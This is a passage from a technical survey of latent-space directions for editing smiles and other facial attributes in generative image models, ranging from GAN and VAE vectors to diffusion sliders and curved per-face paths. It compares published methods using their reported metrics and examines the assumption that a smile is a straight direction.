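The term with k now accounts for the usual link between the movements, so w is less likely to include it, and the edit uses only w. The same joint estimation can also separate smiling from sex in CelebA. Including every available label would be a mistake, however. A surprised look results from several movements, and holding a result fixed can create false links between its causes. For properties without ratings in this collection, such as glasses, the researchers learn a direction from CelebA and project it out.

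Adding the same vector to a neutral face and to a grinning one gives two different smiles. To correct for this, a second network estimates all the facial movements from z, and the program adjusts z until the estimates reach zero, with a penalty for moving far from the original code. A step of a given size then produces a movement of roughly known strength.

To test the directions, Kirchner and colleagues compared edited faces with real photographs of the same person making the intended movement. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.813 with plain directions to 0.823 with the extra ratings and 0.830 with projection as well. The gains are small but several times larger than the margin of error. In the example pictures, projection separated the cheeks from the lip corners more completely. The ratings alone could leave a slight, natural-looking overlap, which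 someone who wants a convincing smile may prefer.

A second result is weak evidence of how clean the directions are. The average correlation between movements, ignoring signs, fell from 0.16 in the real pictures to 0.09 in the generated ones, as measured by a program that rates action units. But the researchers activated exactly one of the 12 movements in each generated picture. Even if every edit were perfect, each pair of movements would then have a correlation of −1/11, which is also about 0.09 in size. The choice of pictures could therefore have lowered the correlation by itself.

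A detector trained to recognise the movements provides stronger evidence. Trained only on real pictures, it wrongly reported an absent movement about 14% of the time when another movement was present. Adding the generated pictures to its training data cut this to about 6.5%. If the edits had regularly raised the cheeks along with the lip corners, training on pictures labelled "lip corners only" would have made the detector confuse the two. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed movements and false alarms, also rose from about 39% to 49%.

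### A network in place of the direction

Kirchner and colleagues try to remove the overlap between directions. *AttDiff-GAN* does not use directions, on the grounds that those for different attributes are seldom perpendicular, so editing one attribute also changes others. It keeps the pretrained diffusion autoencoder but puts an editing network inside the encoder. The encoder's first layers process the photograph, the editing network changes the resulting features to fit the wanted attribute, and the remaining layers turn them into a code z. The change in z can therefore differ from face to face. The diffusion model then decodes z with the photograph's own noise image.

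The editing network is trained much like a GAN. A discriminator compares edited features with those of real faces that have the attribute, a classifier checks the finished code, and a further penalty applies if the network fails to recover the original features when it reverses an edit. Training uses features rather than generated images because backpropagating the discriminator's loss through every denoising step would be slow and unstable.

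On 2,824 test photographs from CelebA-HQ, a separate classifier judged how often each edit succeeded:

| Edit | Diffusion autoencoder with a direction | *AttDiff-GAN* |
|---|---|---|
| Add a smile | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| Remove a smile | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| Make younger | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Make older | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| Average of six edits | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| Time per picture | 3.3 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

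The network did better on every edit in the table except ageing. Its training normally included a classifier, but it still succeeded in adding a smile 98.7% of the time when trained without one, so it probably did not just learn to raise classifier scores. The classifier used to judge the edits is right on only 95% of real photographs, so a success rate of 99.5% probably means that the edited smiles are more obvious than ordinary ones.

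The figures don't show whether overlapping directions caused the older method's failures, because a direction can also fail to produce a smile when the step is too short. A longer step would raise the success rate but also increase the side effects. The paper reports measurements of success and of the edited pictures' statistical similarity to real ones, but side effects were judged only by eye. In its examples, the direction for ageing added glasses, but the editing network did not. The comparison did not include a version of the diffusion autoencoder with projected directions.

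## Smile controls in text-to-image models

A user of a current image model can add a smile to an uploaded photograph by typing "make her smile", but the words give little control over how broad the smile is. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, note that no continuous series of descriptions leads from "person" to "old person", and the same is true of smiles. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, write that rewording a prompt often changes the structure of the whole picture. With a vector, the user can set the step size α to any value, reuse the vector on other pictures, and add it to vectors for other properties.

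Many newer image models are transformers, which have no narrow middle layer to serve as h-space, so researchers add directions elsewhere. One place is the prompt embedding, a list of vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The noise-removing network uses these vectors at every step. Another is a set of identity tokens, extra vectors that some systems compute from a photograph so that the model can draw the same person in new scenes. The third is the model's weights, which normally stay the same for every picture.

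### One person among several

Baumann and colleagues compute a mean difference from prompts instead of photographs. They encode pairs such as "an old person" and "a young person", subtract one prompt's vector for "person" from the other's, and average the results over many pairs. This works because the text encoder includes information from a noun's adjectives in the noun's vector. The encoder processes text only from left to right, so the adjectives must come before the noun. A smile vector could therefore use the prompt "a smiling woman" but not "a woman with a broad grin".

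Because the vector is added to a single token, it can change one person in a picture. In a picture of a woman next to a man, adding it to the token for "woman" mainly changes her, but the rest of the picture may change too. When Baumann and colleagues made a woman on a sofa look older, her furniture and plants also changed. Adding the vector only after the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, which settle the layout, greatly reduced such changes.

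Plain differences also had other side effects. A direction for the price of a vehicle, for example, turned the car around. The researchers therefore trained a second kind of direction. At each training step, the program takes a partly denoised picture of a person and computes the network's predictions of the finished picture for a neutral prompt (x), an "old" prompt (x₊) and a "young" prompt (x₋). It then adjusts the direction d so that adding αd to the token for "person" produces

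x + α(x₊ − x₋)

for random values of α between −5 and 5. The trained directions also worked on words that had played no part in the training, such as "barista" and "Jane".

Training was designed to produce a smooth response, since the formula requires the prediction to change in proportion to α. The plain differences are better evidence of what the model had already learned. They changed the rest of the picture about as much as the trained directions did when used to increase a property, but much more when used to decrease it. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) also finds directions for a single word without changing the generator, by applying PCA or a sparse autoencoder to gradients from pairs of the generator's pictures.

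### Graded expressions in PixelSmile

*PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls the strength of facial expressions in photographs and anime. It covers 12 expressions: happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised, disgusted, confused, contemptuous, confident, shy, sleepy and anxious.

The researchers started with about 12,000 portraits, half photographs and half anime. They used Nano Banana Pro, a Google image editor, to give these faces different expressions at different strengths, which produced about 60,000 pictures. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that can interpret pictures, then scored each one from 0 to 1 on all 12 expressions, and people checked a sample. A frightened face can therefore score high on both fear and surprise, whereas CelebA's smile label allows only yes or no.

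Each person appears with several expressions, as in White's paired photographs, so the data avoids CelebA's imbalance between smiling men and women. But if Nano Banana Pro makes people look younger when it adds a smile, every pair will include that change.

PixelSmile encodes a neutral prompt and a prompt for the target expression, and moves along the straight line between the two embeddings:

e(α) = e_neutral + α(e_target − e_neutral)

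The prompt is neutral at α = 0 and describes the full expression at α = 1, and larger values exaggerate the expression. Hua and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the weights of Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, using Gemini's scores as α. For example, if a face scored 0.4 for happiness, the model was trained to produce it from an embedding 40% of the way from neutral to happy.

Training included two other penalties. The first helps the model separate expressions that are easy to confuse, such as fear and surprise. The model generates both from the same portrait, and the penalty pulls each result towards the correct picture and away from the picture of the other expression. The second uses a face-recognition network to preserve the person's identity.

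### Confusion between expressions

Hua and colleagues measure confusion using pairs of easily confused expressions, such as fear and surprise. They count how often a picture meant to show one expression mainly shows the other, then average the rates for both directions. A model that draws surprise whenever the user asks for either fear or surprise has rates of 1 and 0, so its confusion score is 0.5. The table compares PixelSmile with general image editors, mostly versions from late 2025. Identity is the average similarity between the original and edited faces, as measured by three face-recognition networks.

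| System | Confusion | Correct, six basic expressions | Correct, all 12 | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSmile | 0.06 | 86% | 60% | 0.65 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.11 | 80% | 63% | 0.51 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.18 | 84% | 62% | 0.71 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.37 | 53% | 37% | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.26 | 45% | 29% | 0.69 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with untrained interpolation | 0.24 | 53% | 35% | 0.68 |

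PixelSmile improved greatly on Qwen-Image-Edit, the model it modifies. Its lead over the best commercial editors is less certain. Every reported accuracy for the six basic expressions is a multiple of 1/51, so the test probably used 51 pictures. If so, PixelSmile got 44 right and Nano Banana Pro got 43. The confusion scores may rest on equally few pictures.

Hua and colleagues attribute Seedream's high identity score to weak edits. They expect a realistic change of expression to score between 0.6 and 0.7.

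Gemini 3 Pro both scored the training pictures and judged the edited ones, a weakness InterFaceGAN also had. The instructions given to Gemini describe happiness as raised mouth corners or laughter and don't mention the cheeks, so a high score doesn't show that the whole face is smiling.

### How steadily the smile grows

Hua and colleagues measure steadiness by the correlation between α and Gemini's score for the strength of the expression. They compare PixelSmile with other slider methods. SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext control how strongly an image editor carries out an instruction. Concept Sliders and the prompt vectors of Baumann and colleagues have controls for only two of the expressions, happy and surprised.

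| Method | Steadiness, six expressions | Steadiness, all 12 | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSmile | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with untrained interpolation | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| SliderEdit | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.32 (two expressions) | – | 0.63 |
| Prompt vectors | 0.29 (two expressions) | – | 0.36 |

The comparison puts the last two methods at a disadvantage. They were designed for generated pictures, so editing a photograph with them requires inversion first, and that step probably causes some of the lost likeness.

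Correlation is also a weak test of gradual change. If a slider did nothing until α = 0.5 and then switched at once to a full grin, the correlation between α and the strength of the smile would be about 0.87, higher than PixelSmile's 0.81. The score shows that larger values of α tend to give stronger expressions, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump.

People's judgements are better evidence here. Ten trained annotators compared three methods on 2,400 pictures. For continuity, PixelSmile scored 4.48, SliderEdit 3.16 and Kontinuous Kontext 1.36. For identity, the scores in the same order were 3.80, 1.14 and 4.06. Kontinuous Kontext preserved identity best largely because it often changed the face very little. In the happy-face example, SliderEdit barely changed the expression over most of the range, then abruptly strengthened it. The paper gives no separate scores for smiles.

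Hua and colleagues also blended each pair of the six basic expressions. Nine of the 15 blends looked plausible. Fear and surprise collapsed into one expression, and blending anger with happiness gave unstable results.

### What the model did before training

The untrained interpolation row is the most informative about whether models form smile directions on their own. Nobody had trained Qwen-Image-Edit to respond evenly to embeddings between two prompts, yet plain interpolation gave a steadier response on the six basic expressions than any of the rival sliders. PixelSmile's score of 0.81 is weaker evidence because it followed training on pictures graded by strength, which could have created the even response rather than revealed one that already existed.

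The paper's other experiments suggest that the grading contributed little to steadiness on the six basic expressions. When Hua and colleagues kept the graded pictures but removed the penalty for confusing expressions, steadiness was 0.70, barely above the 0.69 measured without training. Restoring the penalty raised it to 0.81. The penalty concerns which expression appears, not how strong it is, but it may have helped because clearer expressions let Gemini's score keep rising over more of the range.

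The untrained model already had a rough direction for each expression, and training mostly made the expressions stronger and more distinct. But a correlation of 0.69 is too low to show that the untrained path was even.

### Editing the person instead of the picture

Editing an expression in a photograph changes only that photograph. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) instead edit the tokens that encode a person's identity, so that a person who gets a beard or freckles keeps them in every new scene. They use the existing encoders Omni-ID and PuLID with the image model Flux, without retraining any of the three.

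Individual tokens tend to record particular parts of the face. To find the tokens for the lips, the researchers roughly paste another person's lips onto a photograph, encode the image before and after the edit, and see which tokens change most. Five to ten pairs of images are enough, and the resulting list of tokens also works for other people.

They then computed each direction from CelebA's labels in two ways, as a mean difference and as the normal to a support vector machine's boundary. From example pictures, they judged the normal better for subtle changes such as rosy cheeks, and the mean difference better for large ones such as baldness and beards. They suggest that the support vector machine may rely on a few numbers that detect a beard especially well, while drawing a convincing beard requires changing all the numbers that describe it. For rosy cheeks, the mean difference may also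 include makeup and other features that often accompany them, though the researchers didn't test this.

After adding the direction, the program rescales the code. If z is the person's code, m the average code and v a direction of length 1, it computes

u = (z − m) + αv

z′ = m + u × |z − m|/|u|

The new code is then as far from the average as the old one. Suppose z − m is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α = 2. The sum is (5, 4), which has length 6.4, so the program shrinks it to length 5 and gets (3.9, 3.1). Shrinking the sum prevents the code from moving unusually far from the average, but it also weakens the person's other distinctive features. Here the second number falls from 4 to 3.1, even though the second number of v is 0. A very large α would still make all faces alike, as in PGGAN.

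Garibi and colleagues generated 13 scenes for each edited person and measured how similar the faces were to one another. The two versions of their method scored 0.47 and 0.49 on common edits, compared with 0.31 for Weights2Weights, an earlier method for editing identities. The image editor Flux Kontext scored 0.51 when it edited the portrait first and then drew the scenes. But people preferred the new method's pictures overall to those from this two-step version of Flux Kontext 83% of the time, in a test with 250 comparisons across the methods.

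Their tests did not include a smile edit. CelebA's smile label would give a smile direction in the same way, but an encoder that represents a person's identity is unlikely to record a passing expression. Users also seldom want a person to smile in every scene.

### Adding a direction to the weights

Concept Sliders change the model itself. If W₀ is one of its weight matrices, the edited matrix is

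W = W₀ + αΔW

where ΔW is the product of two narrow matrices. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A full matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers has a million entries, while two matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 have only 8,000 between them, so a slider is small enough to share as a separate file.

One could train a smile slider with the prompts "person", "smiling person" and "frowning person". The program adjusts ΔW until the changed model's noise estimate for "person" matches the original model's estimate plus a multiple of the difference between the original model's estimates for "smiling person" and "frowning person". The user later varies α to make the smile stronger or weaker.

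A single pair of prompts can introduce unwanted changes, as CelebA did for White. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison while holding other properties fixed, for example by naming the same race in both prompts. This resembles White's balanced groups but needs no photographs. In a test on 2,500 pictures, an age slider trained this way changed apparent race or gender in 10% of them, compared with 36% when trained on only a single pair and 19% when trained without the low-rank constraint.

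Pairs of pictures can replace the prompts when a change is hard to describe. Gandikota and colleagues generated pairs by varying individual StyleGAN3 channels, which control features such as the cheekbones, and trained sliders on them. These sliders reproduced the changes in Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers also combined up to 50 sliders in one picture. Describing that many changes in a prompt would take far more than the 77 tokens the model allows.

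*VIBE* (2026) used Concept Sliders to make training pictures for an image editor, including pairs in which a surprised person begins to smile. The sliders still sometimes changed other properties, so *VIBE* required the estimated gender to stay the same and the estimated age to change by no more than three years, except when age was the intended edit.

### Training a slider to move evenly

Multiplying ΔW by α does not guarantee that the picture changes evenly, because the result passes through many nonlinear layers. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) give the width of a smile as an example of a property that can jump even when the network's output changes smoothly. Their earlier method, SliderEdit, trained only the two ends of the slider. SliderEdit++ also trains the result at each midpoint to match the average of the results on either side, both in the network's output and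 in the features of an image-recognition model.

Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, instead make the visible change proportional to the slider's position. If x₀ is the original picture, x₁ the fully edited one and D a measure of visible difference, the picture xₛ at position s should satisfy

D(x₀, xₛ) = s × D(x₀, x₁)

Training penalises breaking this rule or the matching rule for the distance to x₁. The small add-on cannot satisfy both rules for every picture and instruction, so the program also tests each slider and spaces its positions to even out the remaining steps.

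On 300 edits, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues measured how much the size of the steps varied relative to their average. A score of 0 would mean equal steps. UniSlider did best at 0.65, which is still far from uniform, and SliderEdit scored 1.20. *FlowSlider* (2026), which needs no training, scored 0.68 but was much less successful at making the requested edits. D counts every visible change, so equal steps in D need not be equal steps in the width of a smile.

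Sliders trained to change an image evenly reveal little about the directions a model had before training. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) trained two sliders for the direction of light on the same model, with the same data and number of updates. One learned from opposing prompts, and its position had a correlation of only 0.11 with the measured difference in brightness between the two sides of the picture. The other learned directly from that measurement and reached 0.998. Training on a measurement can therefore produce an almost perfect scale where prompts alone give hardly any control. Researchers could perhaps train a smile slider in the same way, using a program that measures the lip corners, but the slider's accuracy would not show that the model had a smile direction beforehand.

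Some of the newest controls do not use a straight direction. *Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to compute a separate vector for each value the user requests, then adds that vector to one word's representation inside the image model. To change the hue of a rose, the user chooses an angle on a colour wheel. A full turn brings the vector back to its starting value, which moving further along a straight direction cannot do.

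## When the path to a smile is curved or differs from face to face

The edit z + αs assumes that the path from an unsmiling face to a smiling one is straight and runs in the same direction for every face. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Each face might have a straight path in its own direction, or all faces might follow parallel curves.

### Halfway between two faces

When White blended pairs of faces, he encountered one problem with straight lines, which is that codes near the midpoint are unusually short. A random code of 100 standard Gaussian numbers has a length close to 10, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, because its squared length is a sum of 100 independent terms, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Halfway between two such codes, each number is the average of two independent Gaussians and has a variance of ½, so the squared length is about 50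 and the length about 7.1. This is four standard deviations below 10, and fewer than one random code in 100,000 is that short. Almost no codes land near the origin, even though the Gaussian is densest there, because that region has so little volume in 100 dimensions. The generator therefore saw hardly any codes of this length in training.

White's remedy is to move along the surface of a sphere, using a formula from computer animation. If θ is the angle between codes a and b, the code a fraction μ of the way from a to b is

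(sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ) a + (sin(μθ) / sin θ) b

Two random codes are almost perpendicular, so halfway along the spherical path each has a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length is 10 again. In White's GAN examples, the straight path gave poor pictures in the middle and the spherical path did not.

Adding a smile changes a face's code much less than turning the face into another person's, so points along the straight path lose less length. For two codes of equal length separated by an angle θ, the midpoint's length is cos(θ/2) times theirs, a factor of 0.71 at 90 degrees but 0.98 at 20 degrees.

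A large smile step has the opposite effect and makes the code too long. If the step is αn, where n is the unit normal of the smile plane, and the face starts on the plane, the new length is √(100 + α²). For α = 3 that is 10.4, which is ordinary, even though fewer than one random code in 700 lies that far along n. The length is therefore a poor sign that a step is too large, and correcting it doesn't solve the problem. Moving along the sphere until the position along n is 5, about where gender edits broke down in PGGAN, keeps the length at 10 but shrinks the rest of the code to 87% of its original size. The smile would still be extreme, and the person's other features would be weaker. Garibi and colleagues' rescaling of identity codes has the same side effect.

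The remedy also depends on knowing how the latent codes are distributed. It suits codes drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian, which lie near a sphere, but StyleGAN's W codes do not lie near one.

### How the generator stretches latent space

Even where the generator is well trained, equal steps in the code can change the picture by different amounts. A small step d changes the picture by about the length of Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the code. J varies across the latent space.

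Suppose a straight line between two faces is 4 units long, and its middle 2 units cross a region where the picture changes five times as fast as elsewhere. Four equal steps then change the picture by 1, 5, 5 and 1, a total of 12, so a slider would seem to jump in the middle. A detour around the region might be 7 units long but change the picture by only 7, which makes it the shorter path when measured by change in the picture.

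Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, developed this idea for VAEs. If γ(t) is a path through latent space, its length measured in the picture is

∫ |J γ′(t)| dt

and they look for the path between two codes that makes this length as small as possible. A VAE's decoder gives both an average picture and an uncertainty for each pixel, and they count changes in both. Ordinary decoders estimate the uncertainty badly far from the training data, so they replaced that part with a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. The shortest paths then avoid regions where the decoder has no data.

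On a straight line between a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, the picture changed abruptly from one digit to the other. Along the shortest path it changed more smoothly. Measuring distances along shortest paths also made it easier to sort digits into groups without labels. In three tests, the score for correct grouping rose from 65–78% to 81–94%.

Arvanitidis and colleagues did not test smiles, and a shortest path alone does not provide a way to add one. It connects two known codes, but someone who wants to make a face smile has only the starting code. It also keeps the total change in the pixels small, which does not ensure that only the expression changes, because a different nose can alter fewer pixels than a slightly darker background.

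Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, offer a method that works without a known end point. They take the change that leads from face a to face b, such as one person's smile, and carry it along a path to face c. At each small step, they turn it just enough that it remains a change the decoder can produce there. They then move from c in the resulting direction. On a sphere, an arrow carried this way from the pole to the equator can end up pointing in a different direction in space. On a flat surface, the procedure is the same as the original arithmetic of adding b − a to c.

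A VAE trained on CelebA with codes of 32 numbers learned a surface of faces with "surprisingly little curvature", and straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths along it. Curvature is meant here in a technical sense, in which a rolled-up sheet of paper counts as flat because a straight line drawn on it is still the shortest route along the paper. The set of face pictures can therefore bend a great deal in pixel space while straight lines in latent space stay close to the shortest paths.

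This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for digits, because the two experiments measured different things. Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's picture and left out the uncertainty, which steers paths around empty regions. A path from a 0 to a 1 must also cross between two separate groups, while faces vary more continuously. For an early VAE of the kind White used, the evidence favours straight lines.

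### A separate path for each face

Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, gave up both assumptions for StyleGAN2. They generated 10,000 faces and described each with 17 numbers, nine for the lighting and the rest for expression, age, gender, glasses, facial hair, baldness and the two angles of the head. They then trained a network φ that moves a point through a space of 512 dimensions:

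dz/dt = φ(z(t), t, a)

Here a is the list of 17 attributes and t is an artificial time. A point that starts at z and follows these velocities ends at a W code w. Reversing time returns it to z, so the conversion is invertible. Training adjusts φ to make real W codes with attributes a as likely as possible when z is drawn from a standard Gaussian.

To add a smile, the program runs the face's code w backwards with its current attributes to get z. It then changes the number for expression and runs z forwards with the new attributes to get a new code w′. Because z follows the same Gaussian whatever the attributes are, it should hold what the attributes leave out, such as who the person is. A typical z also maps to a typical w′, so the edit is less likely to leave the region where the generator works well.

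Different faces can get different smile vectors. Suppose W had two dimensions, unsmiling codes were centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and smiling codes were centred on (2, 0) with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The simplest conversion changes an unsmiling code (z₁, z₂) to (2 + z₁, 1.5z₂). It moves a face at (0, 1) to (2, 1.5), a step of (2, 0.5), and a face at (0, −1) to (2, −1.5), a step of (2, −0.5). These steps are 28 degrees apart, while the mean difference would move both faces by (2, 0).

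The training objective does not guarantee that the same z gives the same person. If the conversion also rotated z by 90 degrees for smiling faces only, the smiling codes would have exactly the same distribution, but adding a smile would turn each face into a different person's. This is the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem again. The network changes smoothly with a, which presumably makes small changes more likely than such rotations, but only tests can show whether the person stays the same.

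Abdal and colleagues compared the vectors w′ − w for many edits of the same type, such as neutral to smiling, and found angles of up to 36 degrees between them. This method's edits therefore don't follow exactly the same direction for every face, but a single direction is still a fair approximation. A fixed vector halfway between two that are 36 degrees apart is 18 degrees from each, a cosine similarity of 0.95.

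They compared their method with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, which use fixed directions. The table gives the similarity between a face-recognition network's outputs before and after each edit, for generated faces. The last column is the full method, which sends a change of expression only to layers 4 and 5 of the generator:

| Edit | InterFaceGAN | GANSpace | StyleFlow, all layers | StyleFlow, chosen layers |
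|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Pose | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| Lighting | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| All three in turn | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Judged the same person after all three | 30% | 55% | 90% | 95% |

When only the expression changed, using a separate path for each face made almost no difference. With all layers used, StyleFlow beat InterFaceGAN by 0.005. Choosing which layers to use added 0.016, and GANSpace, which also chooses layers, scored highest even though it uses a fixed direction. On real photographs, the scores for expression were 0.964 for StyleFlow, 0.963 for InterFaceGAN and 0.969 for GANSpace.

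StyleFlow's advantage appears when several edits are combined. After all three, its similarity on real photographs was 0.941, compared with 0.884 for GANSpace and 0.765 for InterFaceGAN. Each fixed vector adds a small error, and these errors accumulate, whereas StyleFlow can compute each new path from the already edited face. The percentages in the bottom row are all multiples of 5, so they may come from as few as 20 faces, but the similarity scores support the same conclusion.

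To measure side effects, Abdal and colleagues compared the angle of the head after two sequences of edits, expression then pose and pose then lighting. If changing the expression or the lighting never turned the head, the two angles would agree. They differed by an average of 10.2 with InterFaceGAN, 10.5 with GANSpace and 1.6 with StyleFlow. The test favors StyleFlow, which sets the head to a requested angle and so corrects any turn the smile caused, whereas the fixed vectors of the other two methods leave the turn in place. Abdal and colleagues made no such comparison for smiles, because the classifier's output for expression was only yes or no.

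The table measures only the choice of end point, because a straight line and a curve that both reach w′ give the same final picture. The shape of the path matters for the faces in between. Abdal and colleagues placed 20 points along each curved path and 20 along the straight line between its ends, then measured the distances between matching points. They report that the two differ "by a factor of 1.5". If that is the average distance, as their description of the calculation implies, it is about an eighth of the average edit length of 12.5. In example pictures of extreme edits, the curved path preserved hairstyles, clothes and head coverings for longer. They also write that a straight version of each face's own path still beats the competing methods, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a direction for each face.

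### The right vector or the right step size

In *UP-FacE*, Strohm, Bâce and Bulling keep the straight step but use a network to compute its direction for each face. The network takes the face's code w, which consists of 18 W+ vectors, and the name of a feature, and outputs a vector s. A second network computes the step size k from the feature's present and desired values. The edited code is w + ks.

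The features are distances between points that a program locates on the face. Mouth openness is the vertical gap between the lips, and mouth shape is the height of the two corners relative to the middle. Nobody has to label any smiles. A user can also raise the corners without opening the mouth, which White could do only after balancing his groups. Training penalises changes in the other 22 features, but the penalty is lighter for those that normally vary with the chosen one.

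To turn neutral faces into smiling ones, Strohm and colleagues adjusted mouth shape and mouth openness. A CelebA classifier judged whether the result was a smile. The comparison includes EditGAN, which edits a face through a map of its parts:

| Method | Judged smiling | Identity | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 76.1% | 0.82 | 36.89 |
| InterFaceGAN | 83.2% | 0.80 | 32.58 |
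| EditGAN | 84.2% | 0.77 | 35.11 |
| UP-FacE | 81.8% | 0.83 | 27.15 |

UP-FacE preserved identity slightly better than InterFaceGAN and produced slightly fewer smiles, but a somewhat weaker edit could explain both differences. It does not explain UP-FacE's better FID as easily, since GANSpace produced the fewest smiles and had the worst FID. Strohm and colleagues suggest that the gain could come from the step size, because a fixed step overshoots on a face that is almost smiling. If so, InterFaceGAN's single direction might do nearly as well with a step size chosen for each face. They did not test this, so the results do not show that different faces need different directions.

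Another of their experiments bears on whether the path is straight. On random edits to five features at a time, one step left an average error of 0.529 in the features it was meant to change. Applying the method three times, with a new vector computed from each edited face, cut that error to 0.318 but increased unwanted changes in the other features from 0.234 to 0.340. With three steps, the code follows a path with two bends, although some of the drop in error may come from correcting the step size.

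### Straight in one space and jagged in another

Skierś and colleagues report what looks like strong evidence against straight lines in text-to-image models. They followed 700 straight paths between the prompt embeddings of different concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, keeping the starting noise fixed, and placed the resulting pictures in CLIP's image space. On average, the direct distance between the first and last pictures was only 17% of the distance travelled from one to the other. They conclude that the pictures' paths are highly nonlinear.

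They also measured an average cosine of −0.47 between one step and the next. On a smooth curve with small steps, the cosine would be close to 1, because each step points in nearly the same direction as the last. A negative average means that steps tend to partly reverse the ones before them. If the pictures made no progress and were only scattered at random around one point, the expected cosine would be about −0.5, because each picture's random displacement is added in the step to it and subtracted in the step away from it. The measured paths are close to that case, so much of the extra distance may be jitter, as small details of the picture change back andforth, rather than a steady bend that a better curve could follow.

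The paths also joined various concepts, and the results do not include a separate figure for smiles. In one example, from "person" to "old person", the pictures appeared to change smoothly, but their path through CLIP's space bent sharply. Skierś and colleagues use this to argue that CLIP organises pictures differently from the diffusion model. A series of pictures that is evenly spaced along a straight line in one model's space can be unevenly spaced along a curve in another's.

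If straightness depends on the space, one can try to train a better space. White already hoped to build a latent space in which straight interpolation would work. Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, start from a model that turns noise into a picture by moving it along a curved path. They train an encoder that converts every point on the path into a list of about a thousand numbers, in which the motion obeys a linear rule. If g₀ is the list for the noise and L a fixed matrix, the list at time t is

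g(t) = e^(tL) g₀

and a decoder turns the final list into a picture. One part of the training, the consistency loss, makes the rule hold all along the path instead of only at its ends.

The smile vector in this space is the mean difference between faces that CLIP classified as smiling and not smiling, and adding it moves a face in a straight line. Because the motion from start to end is linear, adding a smile vector s at the end is equivalent to adding e^(−L)s at the start, for every face. In the original model, the corresponding change in the noise can differ from face to face.

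The consistency loss helped little or not at all with smiles. On faces of only 32 by 32 pixels, the edited pictures scored 0.090 on CLIP's measure of the smile with the loss and 0.093 without it. The rest of the picture changed slightly more with the loss (an LPIPS of 0.020 against 0.016). Turan and colleagues also tested each component of the linear motion separately and scored how consistently it moved faces towards an attribute. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0 means it moved faces away as often as towards. The best component for glasses scored 0.97 with the loss and 0.48 without it, while the best for smiling scored 0.52 and 0.50. A score of 0.52 means that the component, though the best of about a thousand, moved about 76% of the faces towards a smile and 24% away from it.

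This is less surprising than it sounds, because the training straightens the path from noise to picture but doesn't require the path from an unsmiling face to a smiling one to be straight.

### What remains of the direction

StyleFlow shows that whether smile paths are straight depends on the choice of coordinates. In W, its paths bend and point in different directions. If the same faces are described by z and the attributes a, adding a smile changes only the number for expression, so every path is a straight step along the same axis. A suitable invertible network can straighten almost any family of smooth paths that do not cross. We therefore learn little from finding that smiling is a direction in some space, unless nobody shaped that space around smiles, as with the codes of a VAE trained without labels.

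Turan and colleagues prove that their main training conditions fix the coordinates only up to an invertible linear transformation, and they rely on the decoder to select one version. Such a transformation keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, but it can change the angle between any two different directions. Whether a single smile vector exists therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates than whether that vector is perpendicular to the one for age.

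Distance matters just as much, because any smooth path is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If a path turns at a steady rate, the gap between it and a straight line in its starting direction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 0.1 at α = 1 becomes about 0.4 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 3. This fits the results for StyleGAN2, where a fixed vector was about as good as StyleFlow for a change of expression but much worse after three successive edits.

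A fixed smile vector is therefore best understood as an approximation that holds for a given latent space, range of step sizes and population of faces. It often works well for ordinary smiles on ordinary adult faces. In other cases the same formula can fail completely, as when the wrinkle vector had no significant effect on a child's face.

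## The same method in image classifiers and language models

Concept vectors can also be found in neural networks that don't generate images. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can run examples with and without some property through the network and record the activations at one layer. The concept vector is then computed as it is for faces, either as the difference between the two groups' means or as the normal of a plane that separates them.

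The vector can then be used for reading or writing. To read, you take its dot product with new activations to detect the concept, as White did with the smile vector. To write, you add the vector to the activations and run the remaining layers on the result, which changes a classifier's output or a language model's text. A vector that detects a concept well may still be poor at changing the output, and the reverse can also happen.

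### Does a classifier rely on stripes?

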